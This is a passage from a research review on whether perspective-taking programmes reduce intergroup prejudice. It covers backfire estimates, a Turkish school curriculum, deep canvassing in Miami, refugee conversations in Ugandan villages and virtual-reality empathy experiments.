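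Their explanation is that the perspective-taker writes arguments that would convince the opponent. In a hypothetical example, a woman who wants more immigration has to argue for less. If she writes as herself, she might raise the wages of the poorest workers, which she already cares about. If she writes as a typical opponent, she might appeal to national tradition and find her own essay unpersuasive. Consistent with this explanation, the harm shrank when participants took the perspective of someone who held the opposing view but otherwise shared their values.

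These are large, preregistered experiments, but they mainly measure openness to an opinion, not hostility to a group. A person can find the case for a policy less convincing without thinking worse of its supporters. The experiments also compare people who wrote arguments while taking an opponent's perspective with people who wrote arguments without doing so. The perspective-takers may have become less open than they were before, or merely gained less than the others did. Either way, designers would do better to ask users for the best reasons they themselves could accept, or to introduce them to an opponent who shares some of their values.

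Competition may also cause backfires, though the case for this is weaker in group conflict. When perspective-taking leads negotiators to overestimate an opponent's selfishness, they can respond by taking more for themselves, which Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) called "reactive egoism." This could plausibly happen when two groups want the same land or the same seats, but that situation is very different from individuals bargaining over a stake set by an experimenter.

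Group discussion has stronger field support than any of these explanations, because researchers varied it at random in Juba. The Congo results are compatible with all of them. Listeners who thought more about grievances may have felt accused or threatened, found the other side's reasons unconvincing, or been influenced by their neighbours.

### How common is backfire?

A count of backfires should exclude null results, although they are probably the most common disappointment. A null result is a reason not to spend money on a programme, but it isn't evidence of harm. Silva and colleagues cite a 2016 review of conflict prevention in which only 6% of 149 studies were of high quality, and most of those found that the programme had not worked.

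Subgroup findings need even more suspicion. Suppose a programme has no effect on anyone, and a researcher checks ten separate subgroups for harm at the usual threshold. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing significant harm by accident, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A likely example is the apparent drop in sympathy for outgroup victims, which McAuliffe and colleagues dismissed as a false positive.

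Five of the nine field experiments on media and politics that Moehler reviews found at least one unwelcome effect, including those in Congo and Juba. In Vietnam, for example, a news site published the records of randomly chosen legislators to make them more accountable, but those from areas with more internet access became more obedient to the regime. Most of the nine were not about relations between groups, however, and each measured several things, which made at least one bad effect more likely. A program can also cause harm that is unrelated to what its designers were trying to change. Silva and colleagues describe a television show in Congo that made viewers more willing to take collective action, but also less tolerant of diverse opinions and less cooperative with people outside their group.

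Reviews that average across programmes report more positive results. 3ie (2020) reviewed 24 impact evaluations and found small positive effects on social cohesion overall. Its list of five media studies includes Paluck's Rwandan experiment but not the Congolese talk show. In the World Bank paper *Evidence-to-Action Framework for Strengthening Intergroup Cohesion in Divided Societies*, Gassier, Ikindji and Barron count both perspective-taking and educational entertainment among the methods with "proven impacts". These findings don't contradict the Congo result, because an average can be positive even when many of the programmes in it do harm. But "proven" overstates the evidence for perspective-taking, since Buonaiuto found no significant average effect on behaviour.

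A rough estimate from Buonaiuto's figures is that about a quarter of exercises do harm. The 147 studies averaged about 149 participants. For a study of that size with two equal groups, chance alone gives the effect size a variance of about 4/149 = 0.027. If three-quarters of the total variance between studies is not due to chance, the true effects have a variance three times as large, about 0.081, and a standard deviation of 0.28. If they also follow a bell curve around the average of 0.19, about a quarter of them are below zero. Larger studies count for more in such an analysis, and if the typical study had twice as many participants, the share would be about a sixth.

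Most of those negative effects would be tiny. On the same assumptions, between 3% and 9% of exercises would do as much harm as the average exercise does good. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the studies differ in their outcomes, control groups and quality as well as in their true effects, and the bell curve is assumed for convenience. They may also be much too low for a region at war, since most participants were students and most were questioned on the same day. Still, the estimates suggest that backfire is neither a freak event nor the normal result.

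Preregistered trials would give a better count of backfires. Lowe pooled 41 contact experiments with 39,623 participants, and about half of the experiments took place in the Global South. The average benefit is small enough that some of the programmes could well have done harm, for example if meetings turned hostile.

Even if a broadcaster knew reliably how often such programmes do harm, it would not know whether its own did. Paluck could detect the harm in eastern Congo because three regions went without the talk show. A survey of only its listeners would have found plenty of discussion, which the producers had set out to encourage.

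## Programmes in Turkish schools, Ugandan villages and on American doorsteps

Perspective-taking programmes have also had clear successes outside the laboratory, the strongest in south-eastern Turkey, where primary schools had taken in many Syrian refugees. In *Building Social Cohesion in Ethnically Mixed Schools*, Alan, Baysan and colleagues (2021) tested a programme in which teachers spent most of a school year helping children work out what other people think and feel. By the end, these children were starting 64% fewer serious violent incidents than children in comparison schools. Earlier field experiments on perspective-taking had measured only stated attitudes or a single anonymous act, not violence.

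### A school year of "Understanding Each Other"

The curriculum, a book of activities called *Understanding Each Other*, never names an ethnic group. Children watch cartoons in which one character has a mishap, such as falling and hurting a knee while chasing a ball, and then another character has a similar one. They guess what the characters are feeling and fill in thought bubbles. They read a diary entry by a child starting at a new school, then one by a child whose new friend has come from another country. They also play a game of guessing classmates' states of mind, starting with happiness and anger and moving on to subtler feelings.

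Alan and colleagues recruited 80 schools in two provinces and randomly assigned 40 to the programme. The schools had been taking refugees for about two years, so the children already knew each other. The sample included over 6,500 pupils aged 8 to 12 in 222 classes, and 16% of the pupils were refugees. Between November 2018 and May 2019, 124 trained volunteer teachers were supposed to give three lessons a week, in time that Turkish schools set aside for extracurricular projects. Comparison schools used those hours for topics and activities such as hygiene, the environment, art and games. Extra contact therefore can't explain differences between the two groups, because both had the same amount of supervised time together.

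Teachers reported covering about 60% of the material on average, and 16% covered none, mostly because the education ministry had moved them to another school mid-year. The researchers still kept every class in its original group, so their estimates measure the effect of offering schools the programme under ordinary conditions.

They measured some outcomes by watching what children did and others by asking.

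| Outcome | Where the information came from | Difference in programme schools |
|---|---|---|
| Violent incidents started by pupils in the study classes | Log kept by a school administrator for ten school days | 1.21 fewer per school, from 1.88 |
| Violent incidents in which those pupils were victims | The same log | 0.75 fewer per school, from 1.50 |
| Being bullied | Pupils' own reports | No significant change |
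| General conduct | Teachers' grades | No significant change |
| Having a classmate who helps when the child is sad | Pupils' lists of classmates | 4.6 percentage points more likely |
| Trust in an anonymous classmate | Tokens sent in a game, worth small gifts | 0.27 more tokens, from 1.38 out of 4 |
| Trying to see other people's point of view | Pupils' own ratings | About 0.27 standard deviations higher |

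The log covered incidents serious enough to reach the school office or the parents. The averages work out at roughly 75 incidents in the 40 comparison schools and 27 in the 40 programme schools, a big gap but one based on only about a hundred incidents in two weeks. The researchers gave the log to administrators who had no previous knowledge of the programme, though some may have guessed its purpose from the posters and pamphlets visible in programme classes. Recorded violence by pupils in other classes at the programme schools also seemed to fall, though not significantly. Alan and colleagues suggest that the materials or the calmer behaviour spread, but more lenient record-keeping in those schools would produce the same pattern.

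Pupils and teachers didn't report the improvement. The researchers had considered this possibility in their registered plan, since children who learn to notice hurt feelings may become quicker to call something bullying. The measures also differed, because the log counted serious incidents over ten days, while pupils said who regularly hurt or ridiculed them. Both explanations are reasonable, but the fall in violence would be more convincing if pupils had reported it too.

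A bigger limitation for studying intergroup conflict is that the log did not identify individual pupils, so it could not show whether a fight was between a Turkish child and a Syrian one. Because 84% of pupils were Turkish, many of the prevented fights may have been between Turkish children.

### Friends, helpers and tokens

The pupils' lists of classmates are more informative about relations between the two groups. Each child named up to three friends, three classmates who comfort them when they are sad and three who help with homework. Syrian pupils in programme schools were about 25% more likely to have a Turkish classmate who comforted them, and 21% more likely to have one who helped with homework. They were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to have a Turkish friend, but this difference was not statistically significant.

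Alan and colleagues also measured segregation, as the gap between the share of nominations that would cross ethnic lines if children chose at random and the share that did. In programme schools the gap was 14.5% smaller for friendship and 21% smaller for homework help, both only weakly significant. The absolute change can be small. In an invented class of 25 Turkish and 5 Syrian pupils, 29% of nominations would cross ethnic lines if pupils chose at random (2 × 25 × 5 / (30 × 29)). If only 20% do, the gap is 9 percentage points, and shrinking it by 14.5% raises the share by 1.3 points. Pupils in a class of that size make about 70 friendship nominations, so this is roughly one more nomination across ethnic lines.

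In the trust game, a child with four tokens chose how many to send to an anonymous partner. The experimenter tripled the tokens sent, and the partner decided how many to send back. Children in programme schools sent 19% more to classmates and 14% more to children at other schools. They also returned a larger share of what they received. But the children did not know their partners' ethnicity.

The final game did test behaviour toward Syrians specifically. Children could give tokens to a stranger at another school, and a random half of each class learned that the stranger was a Syrian refugee. Programme pupils were about 7 percentage points more likely than comparison pupils to give something to an unidentified child, and about 10 points more likely when the child was a refugee. This is good evidence of generalization, because the recipient was nobody they had met and giving cost them something.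 (Months of lessons on considering others would have told them what the visiting adults hoped to see, but the adults' approval was all they stood to gain.)

Turkish pupils' self-reported ethnic bias did not clearly improve. As in the Nigerian computer course, behaviour changed more visibly than attitudes did.

The researchers measured the effects as the programme ended, so they could not tell whether they last. *Teaching Students Perspective-taking to Mitigate Social Exclusion of Refugee Children in Turkey*, a project page from Innovations for Poverty Action, one of the trial's funders, describes follow-up work to see whether the effects persist when pupils move to middle school and have new classmates. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials of social programmes, an adapted version in Bogotá, Colombia, reaches about 8,000 migrant and local children in 121 schools,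 and researchers are studying its effects. The programme is cheap enough to copy, at $8.20 per child according to Alan and colleagues, or $5.40 according to J-PAL.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep in Miami

Schools can make children attend a programme for a year, but campaigners who want to change adults' minds usually get one short conversation. *Deep canvassing* is a way of using that conversation. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested it in Miami, where the county had just banned discrimination against transgender people and supporters of the law feared a backlash.

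The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks for a particular voter and says he or she volunteers for a local gay and transgender rights group. The canvasser explains that the voter may soon have to decide whether to repeal the law, and asks what the voter thinks. After listening, the canvasser shows a video with arguments from both sides, defines the word "transgender" and says so if he or she is transgender. The canvasser then asks whether anyone has ever judged the voter badly for being different, and suggests that this experience can help the voter understand what transgender people go through. Psychologists call this technique *analogic perspective-taking*. At the end of the conversation, which takes about ten minutes, the canvasser asks whether it has changed the voter's mind, and how.

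Broockman and Kalla recruited 1,825 voters for a series of online surveys that seemed unrelated to the later visits. They randomly assigned half to the conversation and half to a chat about recycling, then compared the two groups using only the 501 people who came to the door. People who open the door to strangers probably differ from people who don't, so comparing them with everyone in an untreated group would mix up the effect of the conversation with those differences. The surveys included a few questions about transgender people among dozens of others, which made it hard for participants to connect the surveys with the visit and give the expected answers.

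People who had the conversation about transgender people rated them about 10 points warmer on a feeling thermometer than the recycling group did. The difference in acceptance lasted at least three months. It appeared among both Democrats and Republicans, and canvassers who were not transgender were effective too.

Three days and three weeks after the visit, the two groups were equally supportive of the law itself. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they registered a plan to define the word in later surveys. With the definition, the conversation group was 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. An attack advertisement lowered support in both groups, but the gap was still 0.30 points at three months. Adding the definition was sensible, but it followed two null results, so the finding on the law is weaker than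 the one on acceptance.

*Science* had retracted an article by LaCour and Green on the same canvassing organization's conversations about same-sex marriage, so the trial mattered partly because it showed that the method could work. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three preregistered experiments with 6,869 voters in seven places. The average effects were 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations, and in the first experiment the effect lasted at least four months. On a typical feeling thermometer, 0.08 standard deviations is less than 2 points. The measures and topics differ somewhat from Miami's, but the Miami estimate of 10 points is probably too optimistic for anyone planning a campaign. Even an effect of 0.08 is useful, though, because most persuasion has no lasting effect.

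### Taking the conversation apart

In Miami, voters imagined a transgender person's situation, but they also heard stories, learned what "transgender" meant and talked to someone who listened without criticising them. Broockman and Kalla acknowledged that they could not be sure perspective-taking was responsible for the results. Their later trials partly resolved this uncertainty.

One experiment in 2020 compared two versions of a doorstep conversation about unauthorized immigrants. Canvassers made arguments in both, but in one they also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judgment. The arguments alone had no detectable effect, while the version with stories and listening reduced hostile attitudes. The arguments-only version is a strong active control, since those voters also talked about immigrants with a canvasser at the door. The experiment doesn't separate the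 effect of the stories from that of the listening, because canvassers added them together.

Kalla and Broockman think that telling stories and listening respectfully both help because they lower people's resistance to arguments. People resist because giving in means admitting they were wrong, or feeling manipulated. A story is harder to argue with than a statistic, and people feel less need to defend their views just after someone has listened to them respectfully.

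A second experiment, about transgender people, included a version in which canvassers shared only other people's stories, on video. It still worked, and the researchers concluded that analogic perspective-taking was not necessary. They also now thought their own Miami result could have come from many features of the conversation, including basic information about who transgender people are.

Kalla and Broockman's 2023 study distinguished three storytelling strategies: analogic perspective-taking, perspective-getting, and *vicarious perspective-giving*, in which people talk about the experiences of an outgroup member they know. According to Larson and Lewis's summary of the results in *Reducing Prejudice toward Refugees* (2024), conversations that used only perspective-getting reduced prejudice durably, and leaving out the other two strategies did not weaken the effect.

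These trials show that canvassers don't need to ask people to put themselves in someone else's place, but the trials don't rule out that people did so unprompted. A voter who hears how an immigrant crossed a desert may well imagine the crossing, and that could be what changes the voter's mind. Kalla and Broockman say that their 2020 experiments cannot isolate a mechanism. Still, on this evidence, canvassers would use their time better by telling a real person's story than by asking voters to imagine one. It would also be wise to include facts, since Adida, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *When hearts meet minds*, report that perspective-getting and information have complementary effects on attitudes toward including refugees.

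### Neighbours talk it over in Uganda

Larson and Lewis used the Miami method in north-western Uganda, which hosts most of the country's roughly 900,000 South Sudanese refugees. In four villages with 521 households, they randomly chose half or slightly more of the households in each village for a conversation of 10 to 15 minutes. About a third of the people they surveyed had been refugees themselves, having fled violence in Uganda in the early 1980s.

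According to the script in Larson and Lewis, an interviewer who spoke the local language first asked about the person's views on refugees and listened without approving or disapproving. The interviewer then told the story of a refugee called Gift, who had walked to Uganda with three young children after rebels burned her village. Gift worked as a translator in a refugee settlement and could usually give her children only one meal a day. The interviewer asked whether the listener had ever struggled to feed a family or felt unsafe. The two then swapped stories about a time when someone had shown them compassion. The interviewer responded to any complaints about refugees only after this exchange, for example by pointing out that South Sudanese people had shared their land with Ugandans in the 1980s. The interviewer ended by saying they hoped the listener would come to support refugees more.

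Six questions about refugees gave each person a score from 6 (least favourable) to 30 (most favourable). The averages were as follows.

| | Before | Straight after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that had the conversation | 22.6 | 25.1 | 23.8 |
| Other households in the same villages | 21.3 | – | 23.1 |

The immediate rise of 2.5 points is weak evidence that attitudes changed, because people answered the same questions twice in one visit, and in between the interviewer had told them which answers would be welcome. Surprisingly, by the later measurement, households that never had the conversation had warmed by 1.9 points, compared with 1.1 points among those that did. (These are the changes the researchers report, which differ slightly from the gaps between the rounded averages.) If the other households were an ordinary control group, we would conclude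 that the conversation had no lasting benefit.

Larson and Lewis argue that the villagers who had not had the conversation themselves were not an ordinary control group, because it reached them through their neighbours. To trace this, the researchers had asked people at the start whom they visited, ate with, borrowed money from and consulted about surprising rumours. The views of households linked in these ways became more similar, and in one village the average gap between them shrank from 5.5 points to 4.4. About 53% of people remembered discussing refugees with another villager since the first visit, including 49% of those who had not had the conversation. Pairs who had discussed refugees grew closer in their views than linked households in general.

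The influence seems to have been both positive and negative. Right after the conversation, 66% of people became more favourable and 14% became less so. People socially close to those who had warmed most ended up warmer, and people close to those who had reacted worst ended up colder. None of these network measures predicted scores taken straight after the conversation, before anyone could talk to a neighbour, which makes it unlikely that connected people simply respond to such conversations in similar ways.

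The study can't rule out the effect of something else that reached connected households during the next few weeks, such as a sermon or local news. The researchers looked for such events and found none. But every village had the programme. Without untreated villages for comparison, it is hard to tell whether people warmed to refugees because of their neighbours or because they were answering a survey about refugees for the second time. The study was also not preregistered, since Larson and Lewis intended it as a proof of concept. J-PAL's statement that the programme reduced prejudice across whole communities is therefore too confident. There is better evidence that neighbours influence whether a person's attitude improves or worsens than that the programme improved the average attitude.

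Larson and Lewis (2026), in *Networks shape political attitude change*, found the same pattern in a larger experiment in sixteen villages. People's attitudes warmed straight after the conversation, and substantial further changes followed over two to three weeks, including among people who had not had the conversation. Neighbours' views again moved closer together, and people near someone who had reacted strongly, whether positively or negatively, shifted in the same direction. But perspective-taking may not be needed to start such discussions. In *Linking perspectives* (2024), an experiment in twelve Ugandan villages, people who received discussion-provoking information about refugees later talked about them with more people.

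The Ugandan results may help explain the Congolese talk show, which also got neighbours talking but seems to have made them less tolerant. Group polarization could account for the difference. The Ugandan villagers started above the midpoint of 18, so most were probably talking to neighbours fairly friendly to refugees, while many listeners in eastern Congo were probably talking to neighbours with grievances. This comparison is speculative, but it suggests checking what a community already thinks before starting conversations there that nobody can steer.

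Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Development Aid Change Attitudes Toward Refugees* reports that business grants to Ugandans, labelled as a share of refugee aid, raised support for refugees' right to work by nearly 19% and for hosting more refugees by 24%. The effects were still present two years after the programme began. If people resent refugees for competing with them for land and services, receiving a share of the aid may improve their attitudes more than hearing a story about refugees' hardship.

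### The militia result that J-PAL removed

A programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo would matter more than any of these if its early result held up. In an earlier version of its policy summary, which gave displacement figures for the end of 2024, J-PAL described "emerging findings" that members of an armed group who engaged in a perspective-taking programme were three times more likely to leave the militia. J-PAL attributed this to greater empathy for civilians.

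The later version, which has figures for the end of 2025, no longer includes the result. J-PAL now mentions only an ongoing programme that aims to reduce harm to civilians by engaging members of an armed group. It gives no reason for the change. Perhaps later data differed, or the researchers wanted to finish the study before publicizing the result.

Even the original claim could not be evaluated, because J-PAL gave no sample size, no description of the comparison group and no rate of leaving. "Three times more likely" could mean 60% instead of 20%, or 6% instead of 2%. With 100 fighters in each group, chance would produce a gap as large as 6 against 2 more than a quarter of the time. Unless fighters were assigned at random, those already thinking of leaving might also have been more willing to take part. A fighter who leaves one militia may also join another. The result can't serve as evidence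 until the researchers publish it.

J-PAL also made the later version more cautious in other ways. It changed the claim that perspective-taking programmes "build more inclusive communities" to say that they can help to do so, and added a warning that media programmes occasionally backfire.

### Was it the perspective-taking?

Length doesn't explain why these programmes did better than most laboratory exercises. The Turkish curriculum ran for months, but the Miami conversation had effects that lasted for months even though it was about as long as the old-man essay task. Trust in the messenger doesn't explain it either, since the Miami canvassers were strangers.

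In all the programmes, participants answered questions aloud or did activities with classmates, so somebody was there to react. Someone writing an essay alone can finish it without voicing an objection or hearing it answered. The programmes also avoided accusing anyone. The Turkish lessons never mentioned ethnicity, and the canvassers were trained to hide their disapproval, which gave people little reason to worry about being judged. Vorauer blames that worry for many backfires.

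J-PAL similarly suggests that the Congolese talk show failed because it gave listeners little guidance, did not help them engage with people outside their usual circles and offered no clear ways to act. These explanations are plausible, but a handful of programmes that differ in dozens of ways can't show which differences mattered. That takes experiments that add or remove one element at a time, and only the canvassing researchers have run them. In their case, the rest of the programme produced the effect, or at least could do so without the perspective-taking exercise.

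It is unclear whether perspective-taking produced the results in Turkey. Alan and colleagues think it was probably part of the reason, because pupils' ratings of how hard they tried to see other points of view rose by nearly the same amount among Turks and Syrians, while other possible causes, such as impulse control and empathic concern, changed less clearly. But children who have spent months learning that they should consider other people's feelings are likely to say that they do. The comparison schools also didn't get newly trained teachers or a structured course on getting along, and either might reduce fighting by itself. The researchers say they remain agnostic about other causes.

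A third group of schools could settle much of this. Its teachers would get equally good training and the same weekly hours, but would teach children to calm down before reacting and settle arguments by agreed rules, without exercises in imagining what others feel. If violence fell just as much there, schools could choose whichever course teachers found easier to teach. If it fell less there, that would be the first solid evidence that perspective-taking itself prevents children from hurting each other.

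## Virtual reality and role-playing games

Pupils in the Turkish schools had to work out for themselves what other people were feeling. A virtual-reality headset helps with this by surrounding the user with the other person's room, street or checkpoint. The film-maker Chris Milk made the best-known case for using virtual reality this way in a March 2015 conference talk, *How virtual reality can create the ultimate empathy machine*. In it he introduced *Clouds Over Sidra*, a film about a 12-year-old Syrian girl in a refugee camp in Jordan. The camera system records in every direction, so a viewer can look around Sidra's room or down at the ground she is sitting on. Milk argued that this makes viewers empathize with her more deeply, and that "we can change minds with this machine". *VR as the Ultimate Empathy Machine with Gabo Arora*, an episode of the podcast Voices of VR, credits the talk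 with popularizing the idea.

If Milk is right, the same story should produce more empathy in a headset than on a screen or a page, and the extra empathy should later change attitudes and decisions. Milk's evidence was that the film had moved an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, people whose decisions affect millions of others. However, they might have found it just as moving on television, and Milk named no decision that any of them changed.

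Researchers have since tested three designs. An *immersive documentary* like Milk's surrounds the viewer with filmed scenes. *Embodiment* gives the user the computer-generated body of an outgroup member. Users can look down at this body or see it in a virtual mirror, and it moves as they move. Most people soon feel that it is theirs. In the third design, users keep a body like their own and meet an outgroup *avatar*, a computer-generated figure that a person or a program controls. A documentary in which someone like Sidra describes her own life is close to perspective-getting. Embodiment is perspective-taking with images supplied by the software, and meeting an avatar is a form of intergroup contact.

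### Becoming homeless for fifteen minutes

Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues (2018), in *Building long-term empathy*, tested Milk's claim fairly by telling the same story in several media. The user loses a job, sells belongings to pay the rent and is evicted anyway. They move into their car, where they have to find a toothbrush, until the police impound it. They then spend the night on a bus, where one passenger may come unpleasantly close and another may try to steal their backpack. Users experience the story in first person and can make small choices, so the simulation falls between a documentary and embodiment.

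In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to go through the story in a headset or to read it and imagine it happening to them. Both versions took about 15 minutes. Immediately afterwards, 82% of the headset group signed a petition for more affordable housing, compared with 61% of the readers, although the researchers had reminded everyone that the measure would raise their taxes. The two groups offered similar amounts to a homeless shelter.

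The 117 people who completed the study also answered surveys two, four and eight weeks later. On a nine-point scale, the headset group's attitudes toward homeless people were 0.17 points more favourable than the readers' on the first day, 0.56 points after two weeks, 0.40 after four and 0.28 after eight. Herrera and colleagues conclude that the headset made favourable attitudes last longer. The early results fit that conclusion better than the eight-week result, when the difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, too small to tell from chance in a group of this size. Nobody measured attitudes beforehand and every participant got some version of the story, so the experiment can't show whether either version improved attitudes.

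Herrera and colleagues report that the headset's advantage in empathy disappeared after the first day, but that conclusion may be too negative. The averages they give differ by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale at the start and by 0.56 points at eight weeks. They seem to have tested whether the gap changed, not whether there still was one.

The second experiment was larger (439 people) and added two groups. One played through the story on a desktop screen, and the other read facts and statistics about local homelessness, with no story to imagine. The researchers measured outcomes only once, immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how the desktop version compares over time.

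| Version | Mentioned feeling present in the scene | Empathic concern (1 to 7) | Signed the petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and statistics | – | 4.79 | 75% |
| Written story | 2% | 5.31 | 63% |
| Desktop screen | 9% | 5.21 | 66% |
| Headset | 30% | 5.16 | 85% |

The headset made the scene feel more real and again produced more signatures than the written story. But people in the headset felt no more empathy than people who read the story or played it on a desktop computer, so greater empathy can't explain why more of them signed. People who read only statistics felt the least empathy, yet they signed more often than those who read the story or played it on a desktop. The headset's lead over the statistics fell just short of statistical significance, so a leaflet of statistics may be nearly as good for a campaign that wants signatures.

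The headset may also have done some harm. Headset users rated the average homeless person as slightly less "evolved" than desktop players did (88 compared with 92 on a scale from 0 to 100), though the difference could be chance. Herrera and colleagues suspect that the bus scene lowered the ratings, because harassment feels more personal when the harasser seems to be standing next to you.

### One minute at a checkpoint

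Homeless people are an outgroup for most participants, but the two groups are not in open conflict. For *The enemy's gaze* (2019), Hasson, Schori-Eyal and colleagues made a one-minute immersive film about an ongoing conflict, the one between Israelis and Palestinians. Two Israeli soldiers stop a Palestinian man and a woman who appears to be pregnant at a military checkpoint. An argument starts, the man reaches into his jacket, and the film ends with the soldiers pointing their rifles at the couple. The researchers filmed the scene once from the soldiers' position and once from the Palestinians'.

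In the first experiment, 112 Jewish-Israeli students watched the scene from the Palestinian side, from the Israeli side, or from the Israeli side while imagining that they were one of the Palestinians. On a seven-point scale, empathy for the couple averaged 4.76 among those who watched from the Palestinian side, 3.84 among those who simply watched from the Israeli side, and 4.93 among those who imagined being Palestinian. Imagining therefore raised empathy as much as seeing the Palestinian side did. On other questions, such as whether the man was only reaching for his documents, those who watched from the Palestinian side gave more favourable answers than those who simply watched from the Israeli side, and those who imagined fell in between.

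In Hasson and colleagues' experiment, the Palestinian viewpoint differed significantly from the plain Israeli viewpoint and imagining mostly didn't, but the Palestinian viewpoint and imagining did not differ significantly from each other. Their inference that the immersive viewpoint was more effective than imagining therefore does not follow. All three groups wore headsets, so the experiment compared camera positions and could not test whether a headset does more than a flat screen.

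*The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction* (Tassinari, Aulbach and Jasinskaja-Lahti, 2022), a review of 64 studies, describes a related experiment that did test that. In it, 100 Jewish-Israeli men watched a checkpoint confrontation either as an immersive film or on a desktop computer. The immersive version led them to judge the soldiers' conduct as less moral and to feel more hostile toward the soldiers. This gives Milk some support, but sympathy for one side of a fight can also come with anger at the other.

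The most striking result in *The enemy's gaze* comes from a second experiment, in which 100 students watched from one side or the other. Five months later the researchers invited them to what looked like an unrelated study, and 55 came. Those who had watched from the Palestinian side still rated Palestinians as more fully human, by about 10 points out of 100, and as less of a threat. They were more reluctant to shoot in written scenarios where a Palestinian might be an attacker. They also favoured a heavier punishment for an Israeli soldier who, in a real event, had killed a Palestinian attacker who was already incapacitated.

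Few studies follow people for five months, and disguising the second survey protected well against demand effects. Still, it would be surprising if one minute of film did this much. The reported effect sizes rose from 0.42–0.58 on the first day to 0.58–0.81 five months later, while in most research on prejudice effects shrink over time. The small follow-up sample explains part of this. With 26 people in one group and 29 in the other, a difference has to reach about 2.0 × √(1/26 + 1/29) = 0.54 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2, the study could therefore only have produced a null result or a large overestimate.

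The comparison group raises the same problem as the remain-objective instructions in the empathy laboratory. No group watched a neutral film, and standing with the soldiers may have made some students more suspicious of Palestinians. If so, part of the difference between the groups comes from that added suspicion. Hasson and colleagues reply that Jewish Israelis take the soldiers' side anyway, since nearly all have served or have close friends and relatives who did. That is plausible, but a group that watched nothing would have settled the question.

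### Wearing another body

Embodiment experiments on race usually measure *implicit bias* with a computer test of how quickly people sort faces and words. A White participant gets a higher bias score for sorting faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words. People find it harder to give the socially acceptable answer on this test than on a questionnaire. But researchers disagree about what the score means, and the test does not measure how people treat their neighbours.

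Early results were encouraging. Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016), in *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, had White women follow a virtual Tai Chi teacher, and those in a Black body showed less implicit bias a week later. But Tai Chi is a calm activity, and users learn nothing about racism from it. Banakou, Beacco and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias*, tested the effect of less pleasant surroundings.

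Banakou and colleagues put 92 White women in a Black or a White virtual body and left them on a busy virtual street corner for three minutes. All the passers-by were White. For a third of the women, some passers-by smiled and nodded. For another third they took no notice, and for the rest they stared, scowled and changed direction to avoid the participant. Women in the Black body had higher implicit bias than women in the White body when the crowd was hostile. The researchers think that bad feelings prevent people from forming new positive associations with being Black. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only about 15 women in each combination of body and crowd, but implicit bias also increased in an earlier experiment set in a stressful job interview.

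This is a problem for designers, because a simulation that accurately shows White users what discrimination is like has to be unpleasant, and the unpleasantness may be what causes the harm. But one experiment in Tassinari and colleagues' review suggests that an unpleasant simulation can also help. Police officers in the United States saw a colleague abuse a Black suspect in virtual reality, then relived the scene as either the suspect or a bystander. Three to four weeks later, in another virtual scene, those who had been the suspect did more to help a Black man whom the police were mistreating. The study had only 38 officers, but it measured helping, which matters more than sorting speed. An unpleasant experience may worsen people's quick associations and still make them more willing to intervene.

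Embodiment may also have no effect on implicit bias. *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias* reports that participants felt strong ownership of the virtual body, whatever its colour, but showed no change on the implicit test. But White participants copied a virtual partner's gestures more when the partner's skin colour matched that of their own virtual body, so those in a Black body copied a Black partner more. Psychologists take such copying as a sign of rapport.

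### Meeting an avatar

Virtual reality could bring together people who would never meet in person, but only one of the 64 studies in the review connected real members of different groups through their avatars. The others used computer-controlled figures, filmed actors or avatars controlled by the experimenters.

Tassinari and colleagues tried the last of these in *Investigating the Influence of Intergroup Contact in Virtual Reality on Empathy* (2022). Sixty-four people played a virtual bean bag game, each teamed with either a Black or a White avatar controlled by a researcher. Teammates took turns throwing the bags through a hole and learned at the end that they had won. The game met the usual conditions for good contact, but playing with the Black avatar made no significant difference to empathy. In an exploratory analysis, participants who felt more strongly that a Black teammate was there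 with them reported more empathic concern afterwards, but this may be because more empathic people find avatars more convincing.

Some virtual encounters have had worse results. In one experiment from the review, liberal American women met a virtual conservative woman. Those whose avatars looked like them wanted more distance from her afterwards than those whose avatars looked like someone else. In another experiment, people who watched a film in a headset of a man describing his life with schizophrenia stigmatized the illness more than people who watched it on a flat screen. The headset group did not differ from a control group, so the headset seems to have cancelled the film's benefit rather than increased stigma.

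### Averages across studies

Pooled evidence supports about half of what Milk's talk promised. *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy* (Martingano, Hererra and Konrath, 2021) combined 43 studies with 5,644 participants. Virtual reality increased compassionate feelings but did not get people to think more about how others see things. It produced no more empathy than cheaper methods such as reading about people and imagining their experiences, and elaborate interactive systems did no better than cardboard headsets. Martingano and colleagues suggest that a vivid scene stirs feelings automatically, whereas understanding someone takes effort that people may not make when using a headset. If so, the vividness that Milk saw as virtual reality's strength is a reason not to expect it to improve understanding.

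An older analysis seems to contradict them. Ventura, Badenes-Ribera and colleagues, in *Virtual Reality as a Medium to Elicit Empathy* (2020), found gains of 0.44 standard deviations in empathy and 0.51 in perspective-taking. But they pooled only seven articles with 335 participants and compared people before and after the experience, and only one of the articles included a control group.

That study shows how much the comparison matters. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others*, van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues (2018) had 180 students either spend a virtual day as the person they were about to play economic games with, spend it as somebody else, or do a neutral activity. Ventura and colleagues record higher perspective-taking scores after either virtual day, but van Loon and colleagues conclude more narrowly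 that participants became more inclined to take their partner's perspective only if they had just been that partner. This is a real gain in cognitive empathy and an exception to the average that Martingano and colleagues found. However, it did not extend to another student at the same university, which is a reason to doubt that it would extend to a whole outgroup.

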